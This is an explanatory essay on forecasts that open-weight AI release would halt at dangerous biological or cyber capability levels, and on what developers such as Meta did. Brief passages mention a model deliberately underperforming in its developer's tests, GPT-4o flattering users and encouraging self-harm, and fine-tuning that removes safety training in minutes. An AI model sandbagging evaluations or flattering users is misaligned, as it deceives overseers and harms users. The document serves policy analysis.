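# Forecasts that open-weight release would stop at dangerous capability levels, and what developers did

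## What open-weight release is and what would count as its stopping

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. People can use a closed model only through its developer's service, where the developer can monitor, limit or withdraw access. Many forecasters and several developers expected open-weight release of the strongest models to end once such models could give real help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Whether they were right depends on what developers published between 2024 and 2026, and on which of four different outcomes counts as an end to release.

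### Weights, and why nobody can take them back

A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Training adjusts them using an enormous body of text, and the final weights hold what the model has learned. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the evidence by Yoshua Bengio and a large group of researchers. Someone who downloads the weights avoids that cost and pays only for the computers to run the model.

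An open-weight release gives away less than an open-source software release. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that most "open" releases leave out the training data and much of the code. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild the model from scratch, but they can change its behaviour through fine-tuning, a short further round of training on new examples. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did. Licences do little to prevent unwelcome changes. Meta's terms for its Llama models prohibited military use, but Chinese military researchers allegedly used the models anyway.

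The same freedom is the reason to release a model's weights. A hospital or a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own machines without sending data to anyone, and no supplier can later alter or discontinue it. Researchers can study its internals. Developers in poorer countries can adapt it to languages that large companies neglect.

A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases from 2025. In April, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and went back to the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which reached more than three million downloads a month. If a similar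 fault had been found in that model, OpenAI could have issued a corrected version but could not have made anyone use it. Sites that host the weights can delete them, which slows casual users, but copies on private machines remain.

A developer also loses safeguards when it releases a model's weights. Much of the protection around a closed model sits outside the model. Separate programs called classifiers scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones, while staff look for patterns of abuse and ban offenders. These safeguards depend on the developer controlling the service. Someone who has downloaded the weights runs the model elsewhere, without the classifiers unless they choose to install them. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, describes such options as "lost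 permanently" on release.

Training that makes a model refuse harmful requests does remain in the weights after release, but it is easy to undo. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* (2025) reports that even safeguards designed to resist tampering can be removed in minutes with a few dozen training examples. So a company with a dangerous closed model can sell access behind classifiers instead of withholding it, but a company that wants to publish weights has to remove the danger first, limit who gets the model, or accept releasing a dangerous model.

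### Uplift and capability thresholds

Uplift is how much better someone does at a harmful task with the model than with the tools they already have. A model that only reproduces a textbook provides little uplift, because people can already get the textbook. Researchers usually measure uplift by giving one group of people a model and the internet, giving another group the internet alone, and comparing their results.

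How much language models help novices with biology varies a great deal with the task. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology problems relevant to biosecurity. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores for comparison. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested laboratory work. In its trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience spent eight weeks on five tasks that together modelled a genetics procedure. The Washington think tank CSIS reports in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) that models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the multi-stage work. The trial used models from mid-2025, which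 were well behind those of late 2026, so its result is a poor guide to what a current model would do. It is still a good reason not to treat a high score on written questions as proof that a novice could carry out the laboratory work.

Uplift also depends on who uses the model. CSIS compares it to adding rungs to a ladder that each actor has already partly built. A state laboratory has materials and trained staff, and a model may supply the one piece of knowledge it lacks. A lone novice with the same help may still be far from a weapon.

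A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which a developer has said it will add safeguards or withhold release. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates models, introduced policies built on this idea in 2023, and Anthropic published one that September. Developers base these thresholds on what a model can do because none of them can yet give a credible figure for the risk it poses. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) recounts how British nuclear regulators use such figures, treating a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below one in a million as broadly acceptable.

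A capability threshold that suits a closed model is probably too high for an open one. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), written jointly by the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, argues that an open model should count as having crossed a threshold at a lower measured capability. Its reasoning is that assessors can examine a closed model with its protections in place, but for an open model they must consider what the most capable outsider could make of it by fine-tuning and how many other people could then download the result.

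### Absolute and relative rules

An absolute rule forbids publishing weights above a fixed level of danger, whatever others have released. A relative rule limits how much danger a release may add beyond that of models already available. Suppose a new model scores 70 on a test of dangerous ability, and the best available open-weight model scores 68. An absolute rule with a limit of 60 would block the release. A relative rule that permits increases of up to 3 points would allow it, because the increase is only 2 points.

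A relative rule tries to estimate marginal risk, the extra risk a release creates beyond that from models and tools people can already get. Such a rule is appealing when, as in the invented example, somebody has already published the 68-point model. A developer who holds back the 70-point one gives up every benefit of release and leaves an attacker almost as well equipped as before. Companies reason similarly about their closed models. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, referred explicitly or by implication to risk relative to competitors' models.

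Williams and colleagues argue that misuse stays at the same level only if attackers know about the competing model, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using the two together. They consider the last condition unlikely and the other two questionable. A famous, well-documented model at 70 could plausibly do more harm than an obscure one at 68.

Repetition causes a larger problem. Once the 70-point model is public, it becomes the baseline for the next decision. Another developer may then publish at 73, and another at 76. Seven such steps after the original release, the best open model scores 91, though no single decision has added more than 3 points. If the best open model scores B and each release may add up to d, then n releases can raise the score to B + nd, which passes any fixed limit L when n exceeds (L − B)/d. A stricter rule only delays this. With steps of 1 point instead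 of 3, going from 70 to 91 takes 21 releases. A post on the forum LessWrong, *marginal risk is bs*, adds that developers do not have to slow down to comply, because they can make the same progress in smaller, more frequent steps, and that every additional developer multiplies the effect.

Warnings about this predate most of these releases. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) raised the concern that each company might behave recklessly partly because it expected its competitors to. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) applied this concern directly to open weights and called comparison with earlier releases a "slippery slope".

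The slide occurs only when the baseline moves, so one remedy is to freeze it. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparing a model with the world before modern AI, for instance with the technology of 2023, from comparing it with the most dangerous models now available. If the tools of 2023 would have scored 20 on the invented test, and the rule allows a model to score up to 40 points higher, no model scoring above 60 may be released. A relative rule with a frozen baseline is therefore equivalent to an absolute rule.

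Gradual increases in capability still have some advantage over sudden leaps. Each point on a test does not represent the same amount of harm, and a gradual rise gives defenders more time to repair software or tighten the screening of DNA orders, though they may not use it. A relative rule also limits leaps somewhat, because a developer with an 80-point model would have to wait until someone else had closed most of the gap between 68 and 80. The rule restrains only the developer who would go first, and it stops restraining the others once one has done so.

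### Four things that "open release stops" could mean

A stopping point is a level of measured danger at which open release of near-frontier models ends, whether by developers' choice or by law. Near-frontier models are close in capability to the strongest models available at the time. Nobody expected developers to stop releasing small or outdated models, so their continued release isn't evidence either way. How far open models trail the frontier depends on the ability being tested. In hacking tests, AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed like closed models released four to seven months earlier. Open models from the first nine months of 2025 had lagged by six to ten months.

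The most demanding meaning is a **general stop**, in which every developer able to train a near-frontier model keeps its weights private once the model passes the stopping point. Open models normally trail closed ones by some months, so a few months without a release would be weak evidence of a general stop. Good evidence would be a gap well beyond the usual lag, during which several developers that would otherwise have published their weights demonstrably had such models and withheld them. A developer that lacks the chips to build a dangerous model has not decided against releasing one. A single deliberate release of a near-frontier model with its dangerous abilities intact would be enough to refute a general stop. Stolen weights would do the same damage, but they would not count as a refutation because the developer did not choose to release them.

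A **leaders' stop** occurs if the developers with the strongest models keep them closed, even if others publish theirs. Anyone testing for it has to name the leaders before checking who published, because otherwise any company that releases weights can be dismissed afterwards as not really a leader. The claim would be confirmed if a leading developer that used to publish its best models stopped and gave danger as the reason. A company that never published its best weights would not count, nor would one that stopped in order to sell access. The claim fails if a leader publishes a near-frontier model above the danger level at which it was supposed to stop. A real leaders' stop could still achieve rather little, because others might publish comparable weights half a year later.

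In a **legal stop**, governments forbid publication above some level of danger. Confirming one would take more than a speech or a bill: a binding rule would have to cover the countries where capable developers work, and a developer would have to have withheld a model because of it. If a developer lawfully published dangerous near-frontier weights in any of those countries, that would show that no general legal stop exists, though a national one might. As of July 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no commonly adopted standard for when a developer should release an advanced model's weights.

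The last possibility is **reduced release**, in which developers keep publishing models, but only with dangerous abilities removed. The main technique is data filtering, which removes dangerous material from the training data so that a model never learns it. The claim is confirmed if open models repeatedly come near the frontier in general ability but score far behind it on danger tests, and still do after skilled outsiders have tried to restore the missing abilities. It fails if fine-tuning brings those abilities back cheaply, or if developers go on publishing near-frontier models without removing anything.

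The evidence on whether removal works is mixed. Casper and colleagues report that filtering substantially reduced models' knowledge of biological risks in several experiments, but that one implementation was ineffective when applied to gpt-oss. They leave open whether filtering can work for hacking, where attack and defence draw on much the same knowledge. Tse and colleagues note that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that a user supplies.

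All four tests require someone to have measured how dangerous the published model is, and often nobody has done so properly. In *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) checked 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026 for four evaluation practices suited to models that anyone can modify. One family met all four, and most met none. If a developer published a model without such evaluations, its decision doesn't show whether it would have held back a model it knew to be dangerous. Outsiders then have to measure the danger after the weights are public.

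## Who expected open release to stop, and why

Few people who expected open release to end wrote down when, or at what level of danger, it would happen. Most of the forecasts with a named author and a date come from 2025 and 2026. Some forecasters expected companies to stop voluntarily, while others expected a government to ban release, perhaps only after a disaster.

### The expected deaths from an open model that helps amateurs

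When Anthropic released its closed model Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it said it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It was most worried about biological weapons. On 9 June, in *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt (2025) asked how bad it would be if somebody published the weights of a model that capable.

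He estimated that open weights at this level would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year in expectation than if such models stayed closed behind good safeguards. Most of those expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which he took to have killed about 30 million people. He thought open weights would raise the chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1% per year". An increase of 0.1 percentage points would mean 30,000 expected deaths a year, so his total implies an increase nearer 0.3 points, or some chance of pandemics much worse than Covid. He called the estimate quite uncertain, because it depends on how many even slightly competent people want to attempt bioterrorism, and a widely reported first attack could inspire more.

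At $1 million to $10 million per life, those deaths would cost $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for that, publishing the weights rather than just selling access would have to raise economic output by about 0.1% to 1%, and Greenblatt doubted that it would.

He thought open release could save more lives than it took by reducing a larger danger. He put the chance of AI systems taking control from humans at roughly 30%, and the expected deaths from that and other causes at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights let researchers outside the companies retrain a model freely and study its internals, and they let the public see what AI can do. He thought both effects would lower the danger. A fifth of eight billion people is 1.6 billion, so reducing the expected deaths by one part in 16,000 would save 100,000 lives, as many as a year of open release would take on his figures. It is hard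 to establish whether open release achieves even that. One reader objected that safety researchers had barely used the weights of DeepSeek's largest models and worked mostly with small ones.

Greenblatt would not campaign for release, which he described as "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. He also thought that people worried mainly about loss of control should not campaign against it at this capability level, because the benefits probably outweighed the harms and open models were popular enough that a fight would use up considerable political capital. He wanted people to press companies to follow their published safety policies and be honest about what their models could do. He thought any company releasing such a model should at least remove virology from the training data and argue publicly for better screening of DNA orders.

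His forecast about release concerns more capable models. He expected open weights to become harmful on balance once models could make AI research progress about one and a half times as fast, or could copy themselves and keep running without human help. He thought open weights would probably also be harmful on balance for models that greatly accelerated research into new biological weapons. He guessed it was "somewhat unlikely that large AI companies or governments would want to continue" publishing weights by then, and concluded that campaigners and policy researchers mostly need not work on preventing deliberate releases of such models. A footnote allowed one exception, that a company might give away a model of any capability to sell more of another product used with it. A reader quoted the guess in the comments and raised a different worry, that a dangerous model might deliberately underperform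 in its developer's tests and that the developer would then publish it in good faith.

Greenblatt estimated the harm that would result if open release continued once models could help an amateur make a known pathogen. He did not predict that release would stop at that level, so an open model that capable would be consistent with his guess. It would refute only the forecasts that release would stop there.

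### What panels of experts expected

Greenblatt gave only his own estimate, but the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards* surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters, people with a strong record in forecasting tournaments. They estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028, first without conditions and then assuming AI had reached one of thirteen abilities. The median expert's estimate rose from 0.3% to 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists at troubleshooting laboratory problems. The superforecasters' estimate rose less, from 0.38% to 0.7%, according to *AI and Biological Risk*, a post in the newsletter Forecasting AI Futures. Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3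 model had already done so by April 2025.

The Forecasting Research Institute also asked what safeguards would achieve. In a scenario where AI had enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% when participants assumed that two safeguards were both in place. Governments would require the strongest models to be closed and protected against jailbreaks, which are ways of talking a model out of its refusals. Major economies would also make sellers of synthetic DNA and RNA check their customers and orders.

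Most of the added risk disappears in that scenario, but the figure does not separate the effect of keeping weights closed from the effect of screening. If most of the reduction comes from screening, a country that screens well could tolerate open models that would be reckless elsewhere, but if most of it comes from closed weights, screening is a poor substitute. The panel also estimated how dangerous a world with capable models would be, which is a reason to stop releasing them, but did not estimate how likely anyone was to stop.

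In a follow-up study, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result of the eight-week laboratory trial in which access to mid-2025 models made no significant difference to novices. The median forecaster expected 27% of the novices with models to complete all three core tasks, against 12% of those with only the internet. The actual figures were 5.2% and 6.6%. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median forecast of 40% for the group with models, while superforecasters predicted 16%.

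Sixty-five of the forecasters answered again after learning the result, and their median estimate of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Twenty-six lowered their figure, 30 kept it and nine raised it. They still thought models could eventually matter. When Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine a later trial in which 25% succeeded with AI and 5% without it, the median rose to 0.7%.

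Together, the two studies show that experts underestimated how fast models would improve on difficult written questions and overestimated how much that improvement would help a beginner in a laboratory. After the trial's results came out in early 2026, a developer could cite them if it leaned toward releasing weights, or the virology test if it leaned toward withholding them.

### Forecasts that companies or governments would call a halt

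In 2025, soon after OpenAI released GPT-5, Forecasting AI Futures estimated when AI models would be able to help people make biological weapons. Its median estimates were that models could already help experts make known weapons and would be able to help novices do so by late 2025. They would help experts develop new agents by late 2026, and novices by early 2028. The post said open models had probably already passed the first of these levels. One reply in the comments was about Agent-3, a fictional system from the scenario *AI 2027* that could probably help novices design new weapons. It said that even "the most reckless AI companies would probably hesitate" to let anyone have weights like that, and added "(I hope)". Like Greenblatt's guess, this puts the stopping point at novel weapons, well above the level at which closed developers had started to add safeguards.

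By the summer of 2026, forecasters were talking more about governments stopping open release than about companies doing so. Moonshot, a Beijing developer, had released its open model Kimi K3 in July, and Fortune (2026) reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on Chinese open models, partly to prevent a crippling cyberattack. On 12 July Nathan Lambert (2026), who follows open models closely and opposed a ban, gave the most specific forecast of the period in *6 months to live for open models*. He wrote that the most likely official action was to "ban or indefinitely delay" any open model meaningfully stronger than GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 or the open-weight GLM-5.2. He expected the question to reach a decision point within six months, by 12 January 2027, because open models were trailing closed ones by a steady margin and one would soon match Mythos, the Anthropic model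 known for its hacking ability.

A month later the blogger Scott Alexander predicted a different path to a ban. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* he wrote that open weights "probably won't be long-term sustainable". He expected a ban only after harm had occurred, because he thought the public hates preparing for disasters and loves reacting to them. Criminals would use an open model for hacking and do billions of dollars of damage, and "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He expected a similar reaction to bioterrorism. Past bioterrorist incidents outside state programmes killed a median of zero people, and he expected AI to make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective. He thought a small attack that killed two people would be enough to bring on a ban. Since he expected a ban without any campaigning, he advised AI safety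 advocates to state the prediction openly and save their political capital for other causes.

Alexander acknowledged the main weakness in his argument, which is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack while attacks would still be small. He answered that better tools would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. His answer doesn't address the fact that a ban after the first attack would stop the next release but leave the weights that made the attack possible on private machines.

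Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, shared Alexander's belief that a single event could settle whether open release continues. Alexander was prepared to wait and see, but the three want open models to survive and argued for building safeguards and release standards beforehand because "one misuse could end openness altogether".

### What prediction markets asked

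Forecasting sites have had few questions on this subject. None of the questions described here was about whether developers would stop publishing weights at a given level of danger, so their probabilities relate only indirectly to that forecast.

The forecasting question closest to this subject appeared in October 2023 on Metaculus, a site where volunteers give probabilities for future events. In *Will there be a frontier open-source AI model on January 1*, RyanBeck, will_aldred and NMorrison (2023) posed the question separately for several years, and 126 people made forecasts. The answer was No for 2024 and Yes for 2025, and Metaculus annulled the question for 2026. A long run of Noes would be equally consistent with a halt in open release and with open developers running out of money or chips.

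Forecasters have also considered legal restrictions. Metaculus' *Before 2028, will powerful open-source AI be regulated more tightly* is about new American legislation that would treat open models more strictly than closed ones. The forecast rose from 25% in October 2024 to 72% by September 2025. Only ten people had taken part by the first date, so the rise may reflect a handful of opinions, and tighter regulation could mean paperwork rather than a ban. By contrast, in August 2025 a larger group of 72 forecasters gave a 10% chance that the US government would have formal veto power over the deployment of frontier AI before 2028 (Metaculus, *Will the United States government have formal veto power*, 2025). A veto would cover closed models too, so the two forecasts do not strictly conflict.

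Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, bet on whether politicians would call for a ban. *By March 2026, will 3+ prominent US politicians advocate for banning open-weight AI models?* required public statements from at least three people who had held high office or been a major party's nominee for it. Each had to call for an outright prohibition, not just regulation. The price was 37% in late October 2025. One trader had bet against it after the White House published its AI Action Plan, and became more confident when OpenAI released gpt-oss, reasoning that the visible safety work gave politicians cover for not asking hard questions. This trader did not expect open release to stop, but believed that publishing sufficiently capable models would soon do more harm than good, if it didn't already.

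Two more Manifold questions concerned Meta. *Will SB 1047 become law?* covered both whether a California safety bill would pass into law and whether Meta would publish the weights of Llama 4. At one point traders gave a 93% chance that the bill would fail and Meta would publish the weights, and a 6% chance that the bill would fail and Meta would not. The bill did fail, and Meta published two Llama 4 models in April 2025. It held back the largest, Behemoth, and *When will Llama 4 Behemoth weights become publicly available?* let traders bet on its release date. Bets on a date don't show whether traders expected a delay because the model was dangerous or because it was disappointing.

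### Four premises

None of these forecasters wrote the argument out in full. For developers to stop publishing near-frontier models because the models have become dangerous, four things have to be true:

1. Somebody detects the danger before release.
2. The developer accepts the evidence.
3. Every capable developer acts on it, or its government does.
4. There is no acceptable course short of withholding the weights.

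There was reason from the start to doubt that developers could tell when a model had become dangerous. Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35% chance that o3, if tested by people skilled at drawing out its capabilities, would exceed the danger thresholds in companies' own policies. OpenAI had deployed it without the corresponding safeguards, and he knew of no public test that could settle whether it exceeded them. Expert judgment was also unreliable. Virologists expected 40% of novices to succeed in the laboratory trial and about 5% did, so a developer cannot simply ask virologists whether its model is dangerous.

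When tests are inconclusive, the decision to release a model depends on what evidence the developer requires. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* concluded in December 2024 that popular fears about AI and biology were "not supported by the available scientific evidence". Later studies and models have overtaken that judgement, but its standard, that danger must be demonstrated, is still in use. Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 because it could not rule the danger out. A developer that waits for a demonstration could see identical results and publish. Both could truthfully say they had followed the evidence, so the forecast depends on whether developers have to rule the danger out or others have to demonstrate it.

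The demand that every capable developer hold back is the hardest to meet, because each additional developer adds another chance of release. Suppose seven developers can each train a dangerous near-frontier model, and each has a 90% chance of keeping it closed. If they decide independently, the chance that all seven keep their models closed is 0.9 to the seventh power, or about 48%. In practice, the decisions affect one another. A shared scare could make everyone cautious at once, while a single release gives the others less reason to hold back, because their own releases would add less danger.

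Several forecasters expected competition to keep release going. In April 2026, three months before he predicted a US ban, Lambert wrote in Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* that bans on open models were "in practice impossible to implement". He argued that training a strong model costs little compared with running one for the public at scale, so if the United States forbade such models, another state would eventually train and publish them. The two forecasts are compatible, because a government can ban open models without ending their release. In July Lambert added that only a global agreement could put a ceiling on open models, and that none was close. He did not think Chinese developers were indifferent to danger. He pointed out that Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, has shareholders to consider, and described China as very sensitive to risk.

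State of AI's annual predictions forecast a move towards openness, in which a major frontier developer would release or promise a frontier or near-frontier open model and justify it by American competitiveness or national strategy. OpenAI's gpt-oss did not count, because it came before the prediction and was a tier below the frontier. The reasoning was that open models draw other countries' programmers and infrastructure towards whoever supplies them. On that view, a government may want its companies to release them even when the companies would rather not.

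Developers could also stop releasing open weights for lack of money, even without any concern about danger. Interconnects expected Chinese open-weight developers to have trouble getting funding, possibly before the end of 2026, with effects on their models three to nine months later. If that ended open release, a forecaster who had predicted a halt over biological weapons could seem to have been right even though the cause was financial.

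Alexander's forecast avoids some of these difficulties because it expects governments to react to an attack, even if nobody found the danger beforehand and no developer admitted it. But governments in every country with a capable developer would still have to react, since restrictions the US adopted in a panic would not bind a Chinese company.

By 2026, many people had proposed alternatives to withholding weights. Özcan and colleagues recommended tiers of release, with stricter conditions for more capable models. In the top tier, as they later sketched it, only verified users would get the weights, and only for approved purposes. Greenblatt suggested removing virology from the training data. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a thread on the Effective Altruism Forum, described an ideal in which open models trail the frontier by a year or two, so that the world could examine each new danger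 before everyone had access to it. The writer was less afraid of terrorists than of a state like North Korea gaining the power to kill billions. Each option would have to prevent more harm as models became more capable, but each also makes a complete halt less likely, because a developer that sees danger can change the model, the timing or the audience and still call the release responsible.

### The case against precaution

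Some critics thought a halt to open release at the frontier would be a mistake, whether or not one was coming. Ben Brooks, a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center and former head of public policy at the image-model company Stability AI, argued this in *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (AI Frontiers, 2025). He believed leading developers were already stopping. OpenAI had approved gpt-oss partly because it was weaker than the closed GPT-5, and Meta was talking about keeping its best future models closed. Brooks called this an unspoken consensus: "open source behind the frontier, closed source at the cutting edge".

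He accepted most of the technical case against open weights and agreed that closed developers' controls measurably reduce misuse, but he objected to making those controls the main defence against catastrophe. A terrorist with a capable model still has to buy materials and get past DNA sellers, and a hacker still has to find an unpatched system. Defences at those points work against users of both open and closed models.

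Brooks also wanted regulators to weigh how confident anyone could be in a risk estimate, as well as the probability and size of the harm. By that standard, he found the evidence available in 2025 too weak to justify restrictions. That year's *International AI Safety Report* had found it unclear how AI affected the balance between cyberattackers and defenders, or what real-world effect it had on people trying to spread a pandemic pathogen. Brooks judged that the best models gave bad actors "only negligible advantages".

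He thought another harm, which he called digital feudalism, was much more likely than this uncertain danger. If the best models are all closed, hospitals, firms and public agencies must rent a critical technology from a few companies and cannot inspect or adapt it. He cited more than 140,000 published variants of Meta's Llama and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen as a sign of how much people use the freedom to adapt open models. He thought rules that exempt only small or cheap models would not protect that freedom, because the exemption would stop applying just as an open model neared the frontier.

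Brooks's claim about negligible advantages now looks wrong, at least for hacking. A year later, Astral Codex Ten described AI systems as very good at it and perhaps superhuman. This doesn't undermine the rest of his argument, because he never held that developers should publish everything. He would have restricted a model that posed an unacceptable risk which no less burdensome measure could reduce, and he was willing to have governments require independent testing and a documented decision before release. He too had a stopping point, but he set it later than the precautionary writers did and expected those who favored restriction to prove that a model had reached it.

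In July 2026, Microsoft (2026) hosted an open letter that urged the United States to build a strong open ecosystem and said that the country's leadership would not be measured by a single frontier model. Nvidia, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and more than a hundred other companies signed it. Anthropic did not. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a statement that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities were a public good. He argued that banning American businesses from using Chinese models would do nothing about misuse, since the people likely to misuse them are not legitimate American businesses.

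Amodei disputed the letter's assumption that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He feared the reverse in biology, where a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with easily available materials, while producing and distributing a defence takes years even when everything goes well. He wanted mandatory tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, and thought the results should be used to judge how much extra risk open weights carry. He also mentioned new training methods that might make open models safer. He wrote that testing would have to be global and include China to work, and he thought China might agree because AI-made biological weapons threaten it too.

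## Meta's promise to stop and its move towards closed models

Meta was the largest Western publisher of open-weight models, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in advance what would make the company stop publishing them. In April 2026 it launched a new flagship model and kept the weights private. This looks like the sequence forecasters had described, but Meta also had commercial reasons to close its best models, and six months later it published the weights of a version of the flagship.

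### The condition Zuckerberg set

In April 2024 Dwarkesh Patel, host of the Dwarkesh Podcast, asked Zuckerberg about the dangers of open release. Zuckerberg said he was strongly in favour of it but had not promised to publish everything. He said that if there were "some qualitative change in what the thing is capable of" and Meta felt it was "not responsible to open source it", Meta would not do so. When Patel asked what sort of change he meant, Zuckerberg would not name one, and said the question was "what things would we not be able to mitigate" once a model had shown them.

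Patel pointed out that if Meta's mitigation was fine-tuning, anyone with the weights could undo it. He gave the hypothetical example of a model that could look at a failed virus culture and explain what to change. Zuckerberg agreed that people acting in bad faith would try to strip out the safeguards and called this an issue, but he answered that AI concentrated in one institution could be as dangerous as AI that everyone has. He argued that wide access would help against hacking, because a weak AI will succeed less often when it attacks a system protected by a stronger one. He did not claim the same for biological weapons, and suggested leaving certain knowledge out of a model's training.

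Taken literally, Zuckerberg's condition should apply to open models sooner than to closed ones, because a developer can do much less to mitigate risks after publishing the weights. He did not draw that conclusion, and was optimistic that Meta could keep releasing open models for the foreseeable future.

Three months later Zuckerberg published a letter making the case for open models. Fortune (2025) quotes his belief that open source was "necessary for a positive AI future". He also thought it safer, arguing that if everyone has similar models, "governments and institutions with more compute resources will be able to check bad actors" (Engadget, *Is Mark Zuckerberg flip flopping on open source AI?*). He added that Meta gave away little by publishing any one model because the field was so competitive.

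On 30 July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg sounded more cautious. In Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a short letter about AI that surpasses human ability, he wrote that such systems would raise new safety concerns, and that Meta would have to work hard to reduce them and be "careful about what we choose to open source". This was less of a reversal than many readers thought, since he had already said in the 2024 interview that Meta would decide release by release. The letter included no test results or threshold, and it did not mention any model that Meta was holding back.

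### The tests behind Llama 3.1

Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, a 405-billion-parameter model, in July 2024. The accompanying paper, *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), reported results from two uplift studies of the model.

Sixty-two Meta employees took part in the hacking study, half of them experienced in offensive security and half novices. Each first attempted a hacking challenge with only the internet, then another of similar difficulty with the model as well. Neither group got significantly further with the model. Because the challenge without the model came first, practice should, if anything, have made the model look more useful than it was.

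Meta tested whether Llama 3 helped people plan chemical and biological attacks. Participants had either no formal training or some relevant training and experience, and worked in pairs. Each pair had six hours to write a plan for a fictitious attack, from acquiring an agent to delivering it. Some pairs had only the internet, while others also had a Llama 3 model with web search, a library of scientific papers and tools for running code. Specialists scored the plans for accuracy, detail and likelihood of success, and found no significant advantage for the pairs with a model. The result was the same for chemical and biological scenarios separately, and for the 405B model and a smaller one.

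Meta concluded that publishing the models carried a low risk of making such attacks more likely, and it published them. The evidence was reasonable for its time. The control groups had no AI model, so Meta was not justifying its release by pointing to models from other developers. The study assessed written plans, not laboratory work, but a model that doesn't improve the plan is unlikely to help much in the laboratory. This evidence doesn't apply to the models of 2026, which are far more capable, but the study does show that Meta could run a test whose result might have counted against release.

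### The Frontier AI Framework

In February 2025 Meta turned Zuckerberg's condition into a written policy, the Frontier AI Framework. Meta started with catastrophic outcomes it wanted to prevent, then worked out scenarios that could lead to each one and the abilities a model would need to help cause it. Meta would test models for those abilities and use the results to assign a risk level, which would determine what it did next.

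Three of the outcomes concerned cybersecurity: an AI that breaks into a well-defended corporate network from start to finish, one that finds and exploits unknown flaws in popular software, and fraud on a very large scale. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces three more, which concerned chemical and biological weapons: people of low or moderate skill might obtain known weapons of medium impact, and highly skilled groups might obtain weapons as destructive as the worst known agents or develop new biological weapons.

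The framework had three levels:

- **Moderate.** The model gives no significant uplift towards any of the scenarios. Meta may release it.
- **High.** The model gives significant uplift but would not by itself make a scenario possible. Meta limits access inside the company and, as DevX (2025) reported, delays release until mitigations bring the risk down to moderate.
- **Critical.** The model would "uniquely enable" a scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. In that case, Meta wrote, "we will stop development".

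The high risk level mattered most for a company that publishes weights. Meta had said "Do not release" for models at that level, and a model would reach it well before anyone discussed halting development.

The policy was weaker than it looked because it depended partly on what other models could do. It covered only models "that exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models", so one that equalled a competitor's fell outside it. Meta trailed the leaders through 2025, so it might never have had to apply the policy. A model reached the critical level only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, which it could hardly do if another public model would have worked as well.

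Meta replaced its earlier framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before it launched its new flagship model. According to the change log, "Stop" became "Develop with Mitigations" and "Do not release" became "Deploy with mitigations". The change to the release rule is mostly one of tone, because the old version already allowed Meta to release a high-risk model after reducing the risk to moderate, and the new one still forbids deployment without that reduction. But Meta dropped its unconditional promise to stop development, and may now continue developing a critical-risk model if it judges the catastrophic risks to be within acceptable levels.

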